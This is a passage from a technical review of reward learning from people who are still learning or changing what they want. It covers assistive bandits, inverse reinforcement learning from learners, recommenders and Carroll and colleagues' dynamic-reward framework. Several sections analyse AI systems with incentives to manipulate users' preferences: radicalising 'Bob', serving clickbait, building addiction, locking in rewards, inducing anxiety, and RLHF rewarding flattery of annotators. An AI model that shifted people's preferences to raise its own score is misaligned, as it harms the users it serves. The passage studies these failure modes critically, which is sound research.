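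A simpler option is to ask the person. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. She concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so its distance from a laptop varies. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it. In their model, the weight θ_i is how much she cares about feature i, and β_i is how much attention she paid to it. Her behaviour depends only on their product, so it is the same whichever one is zero.

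In one method, the robot looks for features that vary unusually widely between a person's demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. If the earlier demonstrations varied in how close a cup came to a laptop, and the person now keeps the cup away, the earlier variation came from inattention. In simulation and in a study with a real robot arm, the robot recovered the reward better with these requests than with random ones. The method assumes that the robot already has a list of the features that might matter, and that its requests draw the person's attention to what they want without changing what they want.

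## When people are still learning what they want

In the models so far, a person acts on the correct θ even when she slips or misjudges her situation. But people often have to find out what they want. In the central fallible reward model, her true reward parameter, θ*, stays fixed while she acts on an estimate, θ̂_t, which starts out vague or wrong and improves as she tries things. In most versions, the reward she experiences is the standard for her estimate, so she finds out whether she likes tea by drinking it.

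A person who is still learning what she wants can learn from how much she enjoys what she chooses. An AI system watching her sees her choices but not her enjoyment, so it has to infer her preferences while she is still working them out.

### A game in which neither player knows θ

*Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, an undergraduate thesis (Chan, 2017), changes what each player observes in the CIRL game. Neither player observes θ, but the human sees the reward after every step, while the robot sees only the actions. CIRL becomes a special case in which the human learns θ from her first reward signal.

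In one example, a person drinks tea or coffee every morning. She gets a reward of 1 from the drink she prefers and 0 from the other, and at first both preferences are equally likely. A robot can make either drink before she wakes up, or let her make her own, which takes effort and lowers her reward by 0.1. If she knows her preference, the robot should watch what she makes on the first day and make the same drink from then on.

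If she doesn't know her preference, that plan is worse than having no robot. Her first choice is a guess, and the robot repeats it every day, so her expected total over 15 days is 7.4. Without a robot, she would learn her preference from the first cup and make the right drink every day afterwards, for an expected total of 13. The best robot makes a drink at random on the first day, lets her choose on the second, and copies that choice from then on, which raises her expected total to 14.4.

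The best plan also depends on how she learns. Chan describes a pessimist who expects −1 from any drink she hasn't tried. The wrong drink gives her 0, which is still better than she expects from the other, so she sticks with whichever she has first. Half the time that is the wrong one, and she gets 0 every day. The robot should make her one of each before it lets her choose. Another person knows her preference after one cup but chooses the wrong drink 20% of the time, so the robot should watch her choose at least twice before it takes over. Chan trained a neural network to act as the robot, and it found all three strategies.

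This game is much harder to solve than CIRL because the human receives new private information at every step and the coordinator method no longer works unmodified. Chan's solution is to limit the human's memory. If her memory can be in |Φ| states, a single decision-maker can treat them as part of the hidden state, which then has |S| × |Θ| × |Φ| possibilities. This helps only if |Φ| is small. If she and the robot have two actions each and she remembers every action, there are about a billion possible histories after 15 steps.

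### The assistive bandit

Chan and colleagues later reduced the game to a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of learning by trial and error that takes its name from slot machines. Each of N options pays a random reward around a fixed average, and nobody knows the averages at the start. In the assistive multi-armed bandit, each round has three steps:

1. The person asks for an option, based on what she has had so far and how rewarding it was.
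2. The robot sees her request and selects an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person receives the reward and sees which option it came from. The robot doesn't see the reward.

The pair's regret is the average reward of the best option minus that of the option selected, added up over all rounds. To succeed, the pair must at least make its regret per round shrink to zero.

Helping someone who already knows what she wants is easy here. If she asks for the best option more often than any other, and her mistakes are independent, the robot can give her whatever she has asked for most. Chan and colleagues prove that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit, however long the game lasts. For two options that differ in value by 0.3, with the better one making up 80% of her requests, the limit is 1.5.

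No such limit exists if she is learning. For some values of θ*, even a learner who sees every reward must accumulate regret that grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the robot sees less than she does. The robot can still help if she asks most often for the option that has done best so far, which is a fairly weak condition.

The helpful robot gives her each option at fixed rounds that become increasingly rare, whatever she asks for. In all other rounds it gives her the option she has requested most. The scheduled trials make her averages approach the true ones, so her requests come to favour the best option. Because the trials become rare, the average reward lost to them per round shrinks to zero. The robot learns which option she ends up favouring, but not how much she likes any of them.

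### How a copying robot can fail for ever

A hypothetical example illustrates why the scheduled trials matter. Option A always gives a person 0.5, and she knows this. Option B gives her 1 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0, so it is worth 0.8 on average, but she has never tried it. She tries B once and is greedy from then on, always asking for the option with the higher average so far.

One time in five, her first try of B gives 0. Her average for B is then 0, so she asks for A, which always gives what she expects, and she never asks for B again. She can also give up on B later, for instance if two failures follow one success. If she acts alone and breaks ties in favour of B, the overall chance that she gives up on it is one in four.

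Suppose a robot copies her most frequent request and breaks ties in favour of the latest one. After a failed first try, it gives her A in every later round, and she loses 0.3 a round, or about 300 over 1,000 rounds. If the robot also assumes she is noisily rational, it becomes more and more certain that she prefers A.

Suppose the robot instead gives her B ten more times, whatever she asks for. There is a 97% chance that at least six of those tries succeed, which raises her average for B above 0.5. She then asks for B, and the robot can give her what she wants. If B had been worth only 0.2, she would have lost 3 in total over the ten trials, which is small compared with losing 0.3 in every round. More bad luck could lead her to avoid B again, so the robot in the proof never stops its trials completely.

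Chan and colleagues prove that a greedy learner and a copying robot can get stuck in this way, so their regret per round never shrinks to zero. Noisy rationality can't represent this problem because it treats slips as independent. A learner's mistake affects what she tries next, and can keep her from getting the evidence that would correct it.

### Poor learners who are easy to help

Someone who learns better alone doesn't always do better with a robot. Suppose every reward is either 1 or 0, and a person follows a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, asking for the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. If option A gives a 1 half the time and option B gives a 1 80% of the time, she leaves A after half her tries and B after a fifth of them. Alone, she spends two sevenths of her rounds on A and never improves.

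For the robot, though, she is an ideal partner, because it can tell from her next request whether the last option gave a reward. The robot doesn't have to grant the request, so it can use her requests just to infer the rewards and choose options with the best available learning algorithm. Chan and colleagues prove that the pair can match the lowest regret possible for a learner that sees the rewards directly.

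They also prove a limit on all such partnerships. If the robot is to have at most a probability p of picking a wrong option, the person's requests must carry at least (1 − p) × log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which of the N options is best. With 16 options and p = 0.1, that is 2.6 bits. She can only pass on what she has discovered, so the robot also has to make sure that she tries every option often enough.

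The researchers then trained robots to help simulated people in games with four options and 50 rounds. The table shows how much each robot changed the person's total reward compared with no help:

| How the person learns | Robot trained for this type of learner | Robot that assumes she knows what she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
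| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might be very good, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning (the Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

A near-optimal learner has little to gain, and the small loss from the robot trained for her comes from imperfect training. In the other rows, a robot with the right model always helped, while the robot that ignored learning did harm in three of the four cases. It was also overconfident about what people wanted. After five choices, for three of the five types of learner, a model that assumed the person knew her preferences gave the true θ* a lower probability density than the prior had.

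A wrong theory of how someone learns can also do harm. The robot trained on simulated people who usually choose the option that has done best so far improved results for all four imperfect learners, but every robot trained on another type made at least one of them worse off. Since no real people took part, it is unclear which of these learning rules, if any, describes how real people learn.

In another version, the robot had to choose in each round between acting itself and letting the person act. The trained robot first tried out options for her, then watched what she chose, and then kept giving her that option. A robot trained for someone who already knew her preferences skipped the first step. Win-stay, lose-shift was less useful in this version, because the robot could no longer see a request without carrying it out.

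### What an observer can learn by watching

These results concern how much reward the pair collects. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues instead ask what an observer who can't intervene could learn about the reward function. The observer must report its current estimate after every round. How accurate these estimates can be depends on what the observer may assume about the learner.

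One possible assumption is that her average regret vanishes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this means that her total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), for some f that grows more slowly than T. A very crude method then works. The observer predicts that whatever she did last is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0. Anyone who acted on these predictions would copy her one round late, so their total regret would be at most

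1 + f(T)

In an environment with states, the observer remembers her last action in each state, and the limit becomes |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states.

This guarantee makes copying safe only if the person would have found the best option anyway. It doesn't cover the greedy person who gave up on option B, because her regret grows by 0.3 every round.

The observer also can't count on learning more than which action is best. If someone chooses tea every time, tea and coffee might be worth 0.5 each to her, or tea might be worth 1 and coffee 0. She behaves the same way and has no regret in either case. Whatever the observer guesses, its average error over the two cases is at least 0.35 per round, measured as the straight-line distance between the guessed and true values. More observation doesn't reduce this error, so the total grows in proportion to T.

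The other assumption is that the person chooses with Boltzmann noise, based on her current estimate of the reward function, R̂_t, and that this estimate converges. The largest error in R̂_t in each round, summed over T rounds, is at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The observer looks for reward values that would explain how often she has picked each option so far. Adding a constant to every reward would not change her choice probabilities, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the sum of the rewards.

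They prove that from the round after she has tried everything once, the observer's total error is, with probability at least 1 − ε, no more than

(2/β) × Σ (1/κ_t) × √(2 log(2|A|(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + Σ (1/κ_t) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

Here |A| is the number of options, and κ_t is the smallest probability of any option, either in her choices so far or in the choices she would make if she knew her true rewards. The first sum reflects the observer's uncertainty about her estimates, and the second reflects her own errors. If f(T) grows like √T and no option's probability approaches zero, the total error grows roughly like √T, so the error per round shrinks to zero. When the problem has states, a similar bound holds for the Q-values, with less weight on states she rarely visits.

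The observer can recover the whole reward function because the person keeps choosing worse options. If tea is worth 1 more than coffee and β is 1, she will drink coffee 27% of the time forever and lose an average of 0.27 a day. If β is 10, she loses almost nothing, but she drinks coffee only about once in 22,000 days, so the observer may wait a long time to learn how much she prefers tea.

| What the observer tries to learn | Learner with vanishing regret | Learner with Boltzmann noise |
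|---|---|---|
| The best action | Proved possible | Conjectured |
| The probability of each action once she has learned | Proved impossible | Conjectured |
| The value of each action | Proved impossible | Proved possible |

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true choice probabilities, summed over all rounds, can be bounded. The conjectured bound is of order β√(|A|T) without states, and β√T times a polynomial in |S| and |A| with them. They prove that such a bound would also limit the loss from acting on the predictions. Without states, their result on values already gives a weaker guarantee for the best action. For example, if every estimated value is within 0.1 of the true one, the option that looks best is at most 0.2 worse than the real best. The conjectured bound would be stronger because it doesn't depend on κ_t.

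In this model, an action taken in a given state always gives the same reward. It is an open question whether the results extend to random rewards, such as those from option B.

### When the observer knows how she learns

An observer who knows only that a person's regret vanishes learns little about how she gets to the best option. If the observer also knows her method, her early choices can reveal much more. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies a learner who tries all remaining options equally often and drops one when its average falls more than 2√(2 ln T / n) behind the leader's, where T is the number of rounds she plans and n is the number of times she has tried each remaining option. When she drops an option, its shortfall has only just reached this margin, so the observer can use the margin to estimate the shortfall. With 1,000 rounds,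 someone who drops coffee after 100 tries probably finds it about 0.74 worse than tea. If she drops it after 200 tries, the difference is about 0.53.

As T grows, these estimates approach the true differences, but slowly, because no method can reduce the error faster than 1/√n and a good learner rarely tries bad options. The less reward she gives up to explore, the less an observer can learn about the options she rejects.

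The learner's method also has to respond to how much better one option is than another. Guo and colleagues give the example of someone who picks at random for a set period and then commits to the option with the best average. Her average regret vanishes, but her choices reveal only which option had the best average. If a learner's method does respond to the size of the differences, an observer who knows its general form but not its exact settings can still learn relative differences, such as that one option is twice as far from the best as another.

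Researchers have extended the idea from bandits to environments with states. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies and looks for a reward function that explains each change. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) uses only the learner's states and actions, but assumes that the learning steps are small and that the observer knows their size.

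The observer can recover θ* in these cases because the learner's own estimates approach it. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) aim only to recover what the learner currently believes about the reward. They point out that without further information, her actions reveal nothing else about it. If a run of bad luck has convinced her that B is worthless, the observer will learn only that she believes this.

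The method is for learners who use Thompson sampling or a similar rule. Such a learner's choice probabilities depend on how much better an option seems and on how uncertain she is. If the observer knows her prior uncertainty and how much the rewards vary, it can calculate her current uncertainty from how often she has tried each option. It can then use her choice probabilities to work out the gaps between her estimates. In one version of the model, if she is equally uncertain about tea and coffee, with a standard deviation of σ for each, choosing tea 69% of the time implies that she thinks tea is better by σ. Early on, σ might be 1. After many cups it might be 0.1, and the same 69% would then imply a difference of 0.1.

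This works only while she is still exploring. Once she has nearly settled on tea, very different beliefs lead to almost the same behaviour. Choosing tea 99.9% of the time implies a gap of 6.2σ, and 99.99% implies 7.4σ, so a tiny error in the measured frequency produces a large error in the gap. The observer also needs to see many choices to measure a frequency. In one set of simulations, the learner made between 500 and 2,000 choices before each update of her beliefs, which no real person would do.

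### Recommending things to a learner

Recommender systems face this problem on a large scale, since nobody knows in advance how much they would enjoy each of a million videos. Yao, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, model a user who accepts or rejects each suggestion but doesn't report how much she enjoys what she accepts. She has a range of plausible values for each type of item, and rejects an item only if its whole range lies below that of some other item. She may therefore accept an item only out of curiosity, so the system learns more from her rejections.

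The system can still find the best item, but it takes much longer. The number of recommendations it needs to be right with probability 1 − δ grows like 1/δ for a typical user, and Yao and colleagues prove that no system can do better. If the system saw her rewards, the number would grow like log(1/δ). Going from 95% to 99.9% certainty multiplies 1/δ by 50 but multiplies log(1/δ) by only 2.3.

A system's early recommendations also affect what the user learns. Yao, Li and colleagues (2022) describe a vicious circle in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations*. If a system happens to recommend mostly comedies, the user becomes good at judging only comedies. She may then reject the documentary she would have liked most, and because she hasn't watched it, she will reject it again next time.

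In this model, the system offers the user two items at a time and sees which one she takes. Her estimates of how much she likes the items can be wrong in any way, as long as they become more accurate for items similar to those she has tried. A number γ describes how slowly they improve, from 0 for an efficient learner to ½ for someone whose estimates never become accurate. Yao and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret after T rounds grows roughly like T^(½ + γ). Ignoring constants, regret after 10,000 rounds is 100 for γ = 0, 1,000 for γ = ¼, and 10,000 for γ = ½. The system therefore learns more slowly when the user does, and doesn't learn at all if she never does. The researchers tested the algorithm only on synthetic data.

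### Robots that model how people learn

A system that can affect what someone learns has to weigh immediate results against later ones. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) analyses this tradeoff for an algorithm that repeatedly advises the same person. The algorithm can make the best use of what she knows now, or give her chances to learn, which takes longer but can lead to better decisions later. In this model, she learns about the world, not about her own tastes.

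To plan such help, the system needs to predict how she will learn. Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, estimate this from data instead of assuming a rule. They treat the person's estimate as a quantity that changes with experience:

θ̂_{t+1} = f(θ̂_0, everything she has seen and done so far)

The estimate can describe her goal, her preferences or how she thinks a robot moves. Nobody can observe it directly, so the researchers assume that her actions are noisily rational given her current estimate, and they train a neural network to find the f that makes her recorded actions most likely. This would normally require solving a new planning problem for every step of every recording. They avoid that by approximating the physics as linear and the reward as quadratic, which gives a formula for her policy. The robot then includes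 her estimate in its model of the world and plans its actions partly to influence that estimate.

In two simulations, a person and a robot shared control of a robot arm, and the robot influenced what she wanted. In one, she wanted to put an object in a tray, not realising that only a different tray had room for it. In the other, she wanted to reach straight for a cup, although the robot knew that approaching from above worked better. A robot that modelled her learning pushed hard at first, changed her mind quickly, and then needed to help less. A robot that assumed her aims were fixed resisted her for a while and then just carried out her commands.

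These simulations provide little evidence about people discovering their tastes. In both, the person's mistake is about the world, since she doesn't know which tray has room or which grip will work. The researchers also gave the robot the correct θ*, so it had nothing to learn from her. One type of simulated person shifted her preferences towards whatever made the arm's movements seem more reasonable, even though the robot was responsible for half of each movement. She would have adopted a wrong preference just as readily if the robot had pushed her towards it.

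Tian and colleagues did test real people, but on learning how a robot moves rather than what they want. Twelve participants provided data on how people learn to steer a robot arm with hand gestures. Ten others then steered an arm that drifted to one side, with and without the robot trying to teach them about the drift. When teaching, the robot exaggerated the drift at first so that they would notice it. Participants gave commands significantly closer to optimal with teaching (p = 0.001), but they didn't feel that they performed better or understood the robot better. The researchers suggest that sessions of about a minute were too short for participants to notice the difference.

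If people can improve without noticing, asking them whether a robot helped them learn may be an unreliable test. The model of learning could also be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. For example, if a person is short-sighted, a network that assumes she is noisily rational will attribute the effects of her short-sightedness to her estimate. Tian and colleagues warn that the robot could then influence her in ways nobody intended.

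## When preferences change and the AI can change them

In the models so far, the person's true reward function stays the same, even when she is wrong about it, but real preferences change. Someone who loved horror films at twenty may hate them at forty, and a system that learned her taste from old viewing records would recommend the wrong films. The problem is harder if the system's own recommendations help to change her taste. The system can then raise its score either by finding films she likes or by changing her taste so that she is easier to please.

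### Preferences on a fixed schedule

Changing preferences are easier to handle if the AI can't affect them. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues model a person and an assistant who play T rounds together. The person has a preference for each round. These preferences can come in any order, but they are all fixed before play starts, so the assistant can't affect them. In each round, the person sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both get a reward between 0 and 1. The assistant sees the reward but not the preference.

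For example, suppose someone's taste in breakfast varies from day to day, and her kitchen assistant has only a few buttons. Each meal suits some of her tastes, and she and the assistant must choose one meal per button so that at least one of them suits her on as many days as possible. This is the maximum coverage problem. Repeatedly adding the meal that suits her on the most additional days achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are the same, which most experts doubt.

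Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that in any game of this kind, a person and an assistant can efficiently learn to approach 63% of the reward that the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. Over T rounds, their total shortfall from that target grows roughly like T^(3/4), so the shortfall per round shrinks to zero. If the two agree on a code before play, the total shortfall grows roughly like √T. Ignoring constants, this reduces the shortfall after 10,000 rounds from 1,000 to 100. The method works because the person rarely changes what her actions mean, and the assistant adapts quickly when she does. As in CIRL, though, the person has to follow her half of the algorithm.

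The guarantee fails if the preferences can respond to earlier rounds. Suppose there are three possible preferences and two buttons, and the pair scores 1 whenever the assistant identifies the current preference. In hindsight, a fixed code covering the two most common preferences would have been right at least two thirds of the time. But an opponent who sees all the earlier rounds can pick a preference each round that the pair has at most a 50% chance of communicating. The pair then scores at least a sixth of a point less per round, on average, than the fixed code, however long it plays. This argument doesn't rule out reaching 63% of the best score with three preferences and two buttons, but it does with five preferences and four buttons.

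This shows that the guarantee depends on the fixed schedule. It doesn't prove that learning fails whenever tastes respond to experience, because no opponent chooses people's tastes. Without a fixed schedule, the comparison with hindsight also becomes questionable, because it holds the list of preferences constant even though different breakfasts might have led to different tastes.

### Reward functions that the AI can change

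Carroll and colleagues model the case in which the AI's actions affect what the person wants. Their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP) has the states and actions of an ordinary Markov decision process, together with:

- Θ, the set of reward parameters the person could come to have;
- T(s_{t+1}, θ_{t+1} | s_t, θ_t, a_t), a transition rule for both the world and the person;
- R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), a separate reward function for each θ in Θ.

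In practice, R_θ is whatever the best available reward learning method would infer from the person while her parameter is θ. Each version of the person can judge any event, including events that happen when her parameter has a different value. For example, a sober person can have views about how her friends should treat her when she is drunk, and she may disagree with those views once she is drunk.

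A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ over the whole period. If one policy is optimal with respect to every θ in Θ, it is natural to call it the right one. If no such policy exists, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous, and the AI's designer needs some way to decide which values of θ should count.

Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing for a step turns him back. His two versions score the AI's actions as follows:

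| AI's action | Bob as he is now | Bob as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

Bob currently wants never to see this material, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he did become one, he would want always to see it, even if he then lost interest. No policy is best under both sets of preferences, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

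One apparently reasonable way to choose is to score each step by what Bob wants at that step. Carroll and colleagues call the total real-time reward:

Σ R_{θ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The first exposure scores −100, because Bob still has his present taste. Every later exposure scores 100. Over two steps, showing him conspiracy theories scores a total of 0 and doing nothing scores 20. The totals are 100 and 30 over three steps, and 800 and 100 over ten. So for any period of three steps or more, a system that maximises real-time reward turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

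In experiments, conversations with AI have changed what people believe, sometimes for the better. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. It also cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given basic facts about the people it was addressing, was more persuasive than humans 64% of the time. These studies show that AI can influence people, but not that a system trained on clicks or approval would discover and use that influence over long periods. Carroll and colleagues describe this as an open empirical question for recommender systems.

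### Why the planning horizon isn't a cure

To say that an AI influences someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with inaction, in which the AI does nothing at every step. A policy influences the person if the sequences θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … have different probabilities under it than under inaction. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences her. Influence includes accidental effects, so the AI doesn't have to aim at changing her or represent her preferences at all.

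Maximising real-time reward provably creates influence incentives under fairly weak conditions. The theorem covers finite, deterministic environments in which the person has two possible reward functions and a particular action permanently replaces her original one with the other. Suppose some policy can earn a higher average reward per step after the change, measured by her new reward function, than any policy can earn without the change, measured by her original one. Then, if the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes her reward function, because the change loses a finite amount of reward while the gain keeps growing. If the change loses 1,000 units of reward and then adds 1 per step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

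Making the AI plan only a step or two ahead can therefore prevent some kinds of influence, but it can encourage kinds that raise reward immediately. A system that planned two steps ahead would leave Bob alone. But suppose a reader who trusts a news site gets a reward of 5 from an ordinary article and 8 from clickbait, and clickbait leaves her so disillusioned that the next article is worth only 1, whatever it is. A system that plans one step ahead will show her clickbait. One that plans further ahead will account for the lower reward later and show her ordinary articles, at least until the last step of its plan. YouTube tried longer horizons partly for this reason.

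A longer horizon can also make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as building an addiction. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, the AI must commit to one of two courses. Influencing the person gives a reward of −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Doing nothing gives 1 per step. Influence is optimal only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They also construct a case in which influence is optimal for every odd horizon and suboptimal for every even one. That case is contrived, but it shows there is no general rule about which horizons are safe.

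It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. A recommender might always pick the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session. If its developers retrain it on sessions that its earlier choices helped produce, its predictions come to reflect what it will recommend later in the session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining leads to the same policy as planning for the whole session, even though the recommender seems to make one choice at a time. Real recommenders differ from this simplified case, and nobody has measured how much the differences matter.

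### Eight objectives

Since the horizon doesn't solve the problem, the designer has to decide which version of the person should judge each step. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers and show that each can go wrong. One test case, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is about a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though an AI assistant could motivate him to start. If he becomes a poet, he will dislike the life.

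The table gives the optimal policy under each objective for Bob, starting with his present taste, and for Derek, starting with his ambition.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing | Rewards changing people into versions that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage him until the last step | Ignores everyone she was before, so any change she ends up approving of is allowed |
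| Initial reward | The person at the start | Do nothing | Encourage him | Locks in her first preferences, and can make her later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have been at each step without the AI | Do nothing | Encourage him | Gives up on helping her to develop better preferences, and can still cause harmful influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how she changes | Do nothing | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |
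| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step only | Do nothing | Encourage him | Allows clickbait and limits what the AI can plan |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer selects | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Someone has to select it, and serving it can still change her into someone else |
| Pareto unambiguous desirability | Every version she could become | Do nothing | Do nothing | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

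Current training methods roughly match some of these objectives. Training a recommender on clicks with reinforcement learning is close to optimizing real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward because annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them. It also resembles myopic reward if it optimizes one reply at a time. Learning a reward model once and then using it to train a chatbot on long simulated conversations would be close to optimizing initial reward.

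### Real-time reward

The case for real-time reward is that each moment should be judged by the person living through it. But an AI that maximizes this reward can do something that every version of the person opposes. Suppose that in her ordinary state someone gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced, and that in the altered state that influence produces she gives 25 and 20. She prefers to be left alone in both states. Over ten steps, leaving her alone yields a total reward of 50. Influencing her for nine steps and leaving her alone on the tenth yields 0 + (8 × 20) + 25 = 185, so the AI chooses the second plan.

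The result depends on comparing scores between the two states. If we subtract 20 from both of her scores in the altered state, her preferences in that state stay the same, but the AI now does best by leaving her alone. Behaviour usually doesn't reveal such constants, as the earlier sections explained. So two reward learning methods could infer the same preferences in each state and still differ on whether the AI should change her.

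A defender of real-time reward could reply that the scores measure how good her life feels on a common scale, so 20 is better than 5. Carroll and colleagues concede that this reading is possible, but answer that if all versions of her agree that they don't want to be influenced, an AI should respect that. Better measurement would not settle this disagreement, because it is about whether more happiness can justify a change that someone doesn't want.

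Another reply is that Bob's numbers must be wrong. If becoming a conspiracy theorist is so bad, his present self should give the first exposure a score far below −100, and the score should be even lower if the period ahead is longer. Carroll and colleagues object that this would let present Bob adjust his score to get the outcome he wants. The conspiracy theorist could do the same in the other direction, and the two would keep making their scores more extreme to outweigh each other, without limit.

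### Initial reward, lock-in and the reluctant poet

Scoring everything by the person's initial reward function means the AI can't raise its scores by changing the function used for scoring, but it can still have an incentive to influence her. This scoring protects Bob if the AI meets him before he has become a conspiracy theorist. If it meets him afterwards, the optimal policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories for ever and, if he loses interest, to draw him back in against his current wishes. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his reward function from time to time might not help, because the AI would have kept his preferences the same, so he would give the same answers.

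They also describe lock-in in the cooking game *Overcooked*, where a player and a robot put onions into pots and deliver finished dishes. Suppose the player starts out enjoying only deliveries but comes to enjoy whatever he does. Each dish needs three onions, so a player who likes handling onions can enjoy himself more often than one who likes only deliveries. A robot that maximises initial reward would stop him from picking up an onion, even when picking it up would raise the game score, because he might come to like it and make fewer deliveries. A robot that maximises real-time reward would block his deliveries until he gave up and learned to like onions.

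Maximizing initial reward can also push people away from the preferences it is supposed to serve. Derek's initial reward function is maximized when the AI makes him a poet and keeps him one. This turns him into someone who dislikes being a poet and scores his life −10 at every step. The AI would make the same choice however low that score was, because it counts only the scores from his initial reward function.

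Derek's case is less clear than Bob's. He wanted to be a poet even at the cost of his happiness, and many people think hard ambitions are worth pursuing. An assistant that gave up on every project as soon as he stopped enjoying it would also serve him badly. But this objective still seems wrong, because nothing he felt or decided later could make the AI stop.

In a third example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can't change this habit, but it can make him so anxious about dehydration that he raises his target to three and then drinks two. His score rises from −1 to 0 under his original reward function, but it is −5 under his new one, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

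### Privileged reward

If we knew which version of a person was right, we could score everything by that version's reward function. The models in the previous section do this when they assume a fixed θ* and treat any departure from it as a mistake. A much more ambitious example is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. It aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were.

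There are two ways to find out what such an ideal version wants, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that either will work. One is to correct the feedback people actually give for their mistakes, which requires a reliable theory of those mistakes. The other is to put someone into the ideal state and ask, but nobody can be made fully informed and impartial. One philosopher who defended this kind of standard thought that the ideal observer would have to be omniscient.

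Even the right choice of θ* doesn't guarantee that the person will end up with those preferences. If the designer decides that ambitious Derek is the real one, the AI will serve him by turning him into the unhappy poet. A sum of R_θ* over events doesn't count who the person becomes, so an AI meant to bring out someone's better self needs an objective that also counts this.

### When no version may be worse off

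Carroll and colleagues' own proposal avoids choosing between versions. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every version of the person likes it at least as much as inaction:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward from policy π, measured throughout by R_θ. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks a Pareto efficient one, meaning that no other passing policy is better for some version and at least as good for all the rest.

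This rule allows some influence. In one example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can encourage either career or leave Taylor stuck. The cook and the teacher would each prefer their own career, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The AI may therefore encourage either career, and the rule doesn't specify which, although the choice determines whether Taylor becomes a cook or a teacher.

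Only inaction satisfies the rule for Bob. Over ten steps, his present self values being shown conspiracy theories at −1,000 and inaction at 100. In general, the more a person's possible versions disagree, the less the rule allows the AI to do. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule for this, arguing that it would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if an AI can do nothing that is unambiguously good, its developers should ask whether to build it at all.

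The rule also gives a veto to versions of the person that we might not want to consult. Θ includes every version that any policy could produce, even those that only manipulation could produce. Suppose an AI could help Bob recognise unreliable sources. The conspiracy theorist he could become under a different policy might object, and that objection would be enough to forbid the help, even if Bob would never become a conspiracy theorist under the policy of helping him.

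Unanimity doesn't always protect people from bad influence, either. In Charlie's case, the rule selects the policy of raising his target to three. All his versions would like him to drink more, and none of them can object to the anxiety, because R_θ scores what happens in the world and doesn't depend on which version of Charlie is living through it. Carroll and colleagues suggest that reward functions might need to score changes in θ as well, so that someone could say directly that she doesn't want to be made anxious. That would fix Charlie's case, but different versions of a person could also disagree about which changes are acceptable.

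### Is there a neutral target?

Carroll and colleagues argue that there may be no formula that gives the right answer in every case. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While she is tired, she rates being nudged −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge gives her energy, and she then rates being nudged 100 and being left alone −100, even for times when she is tired.

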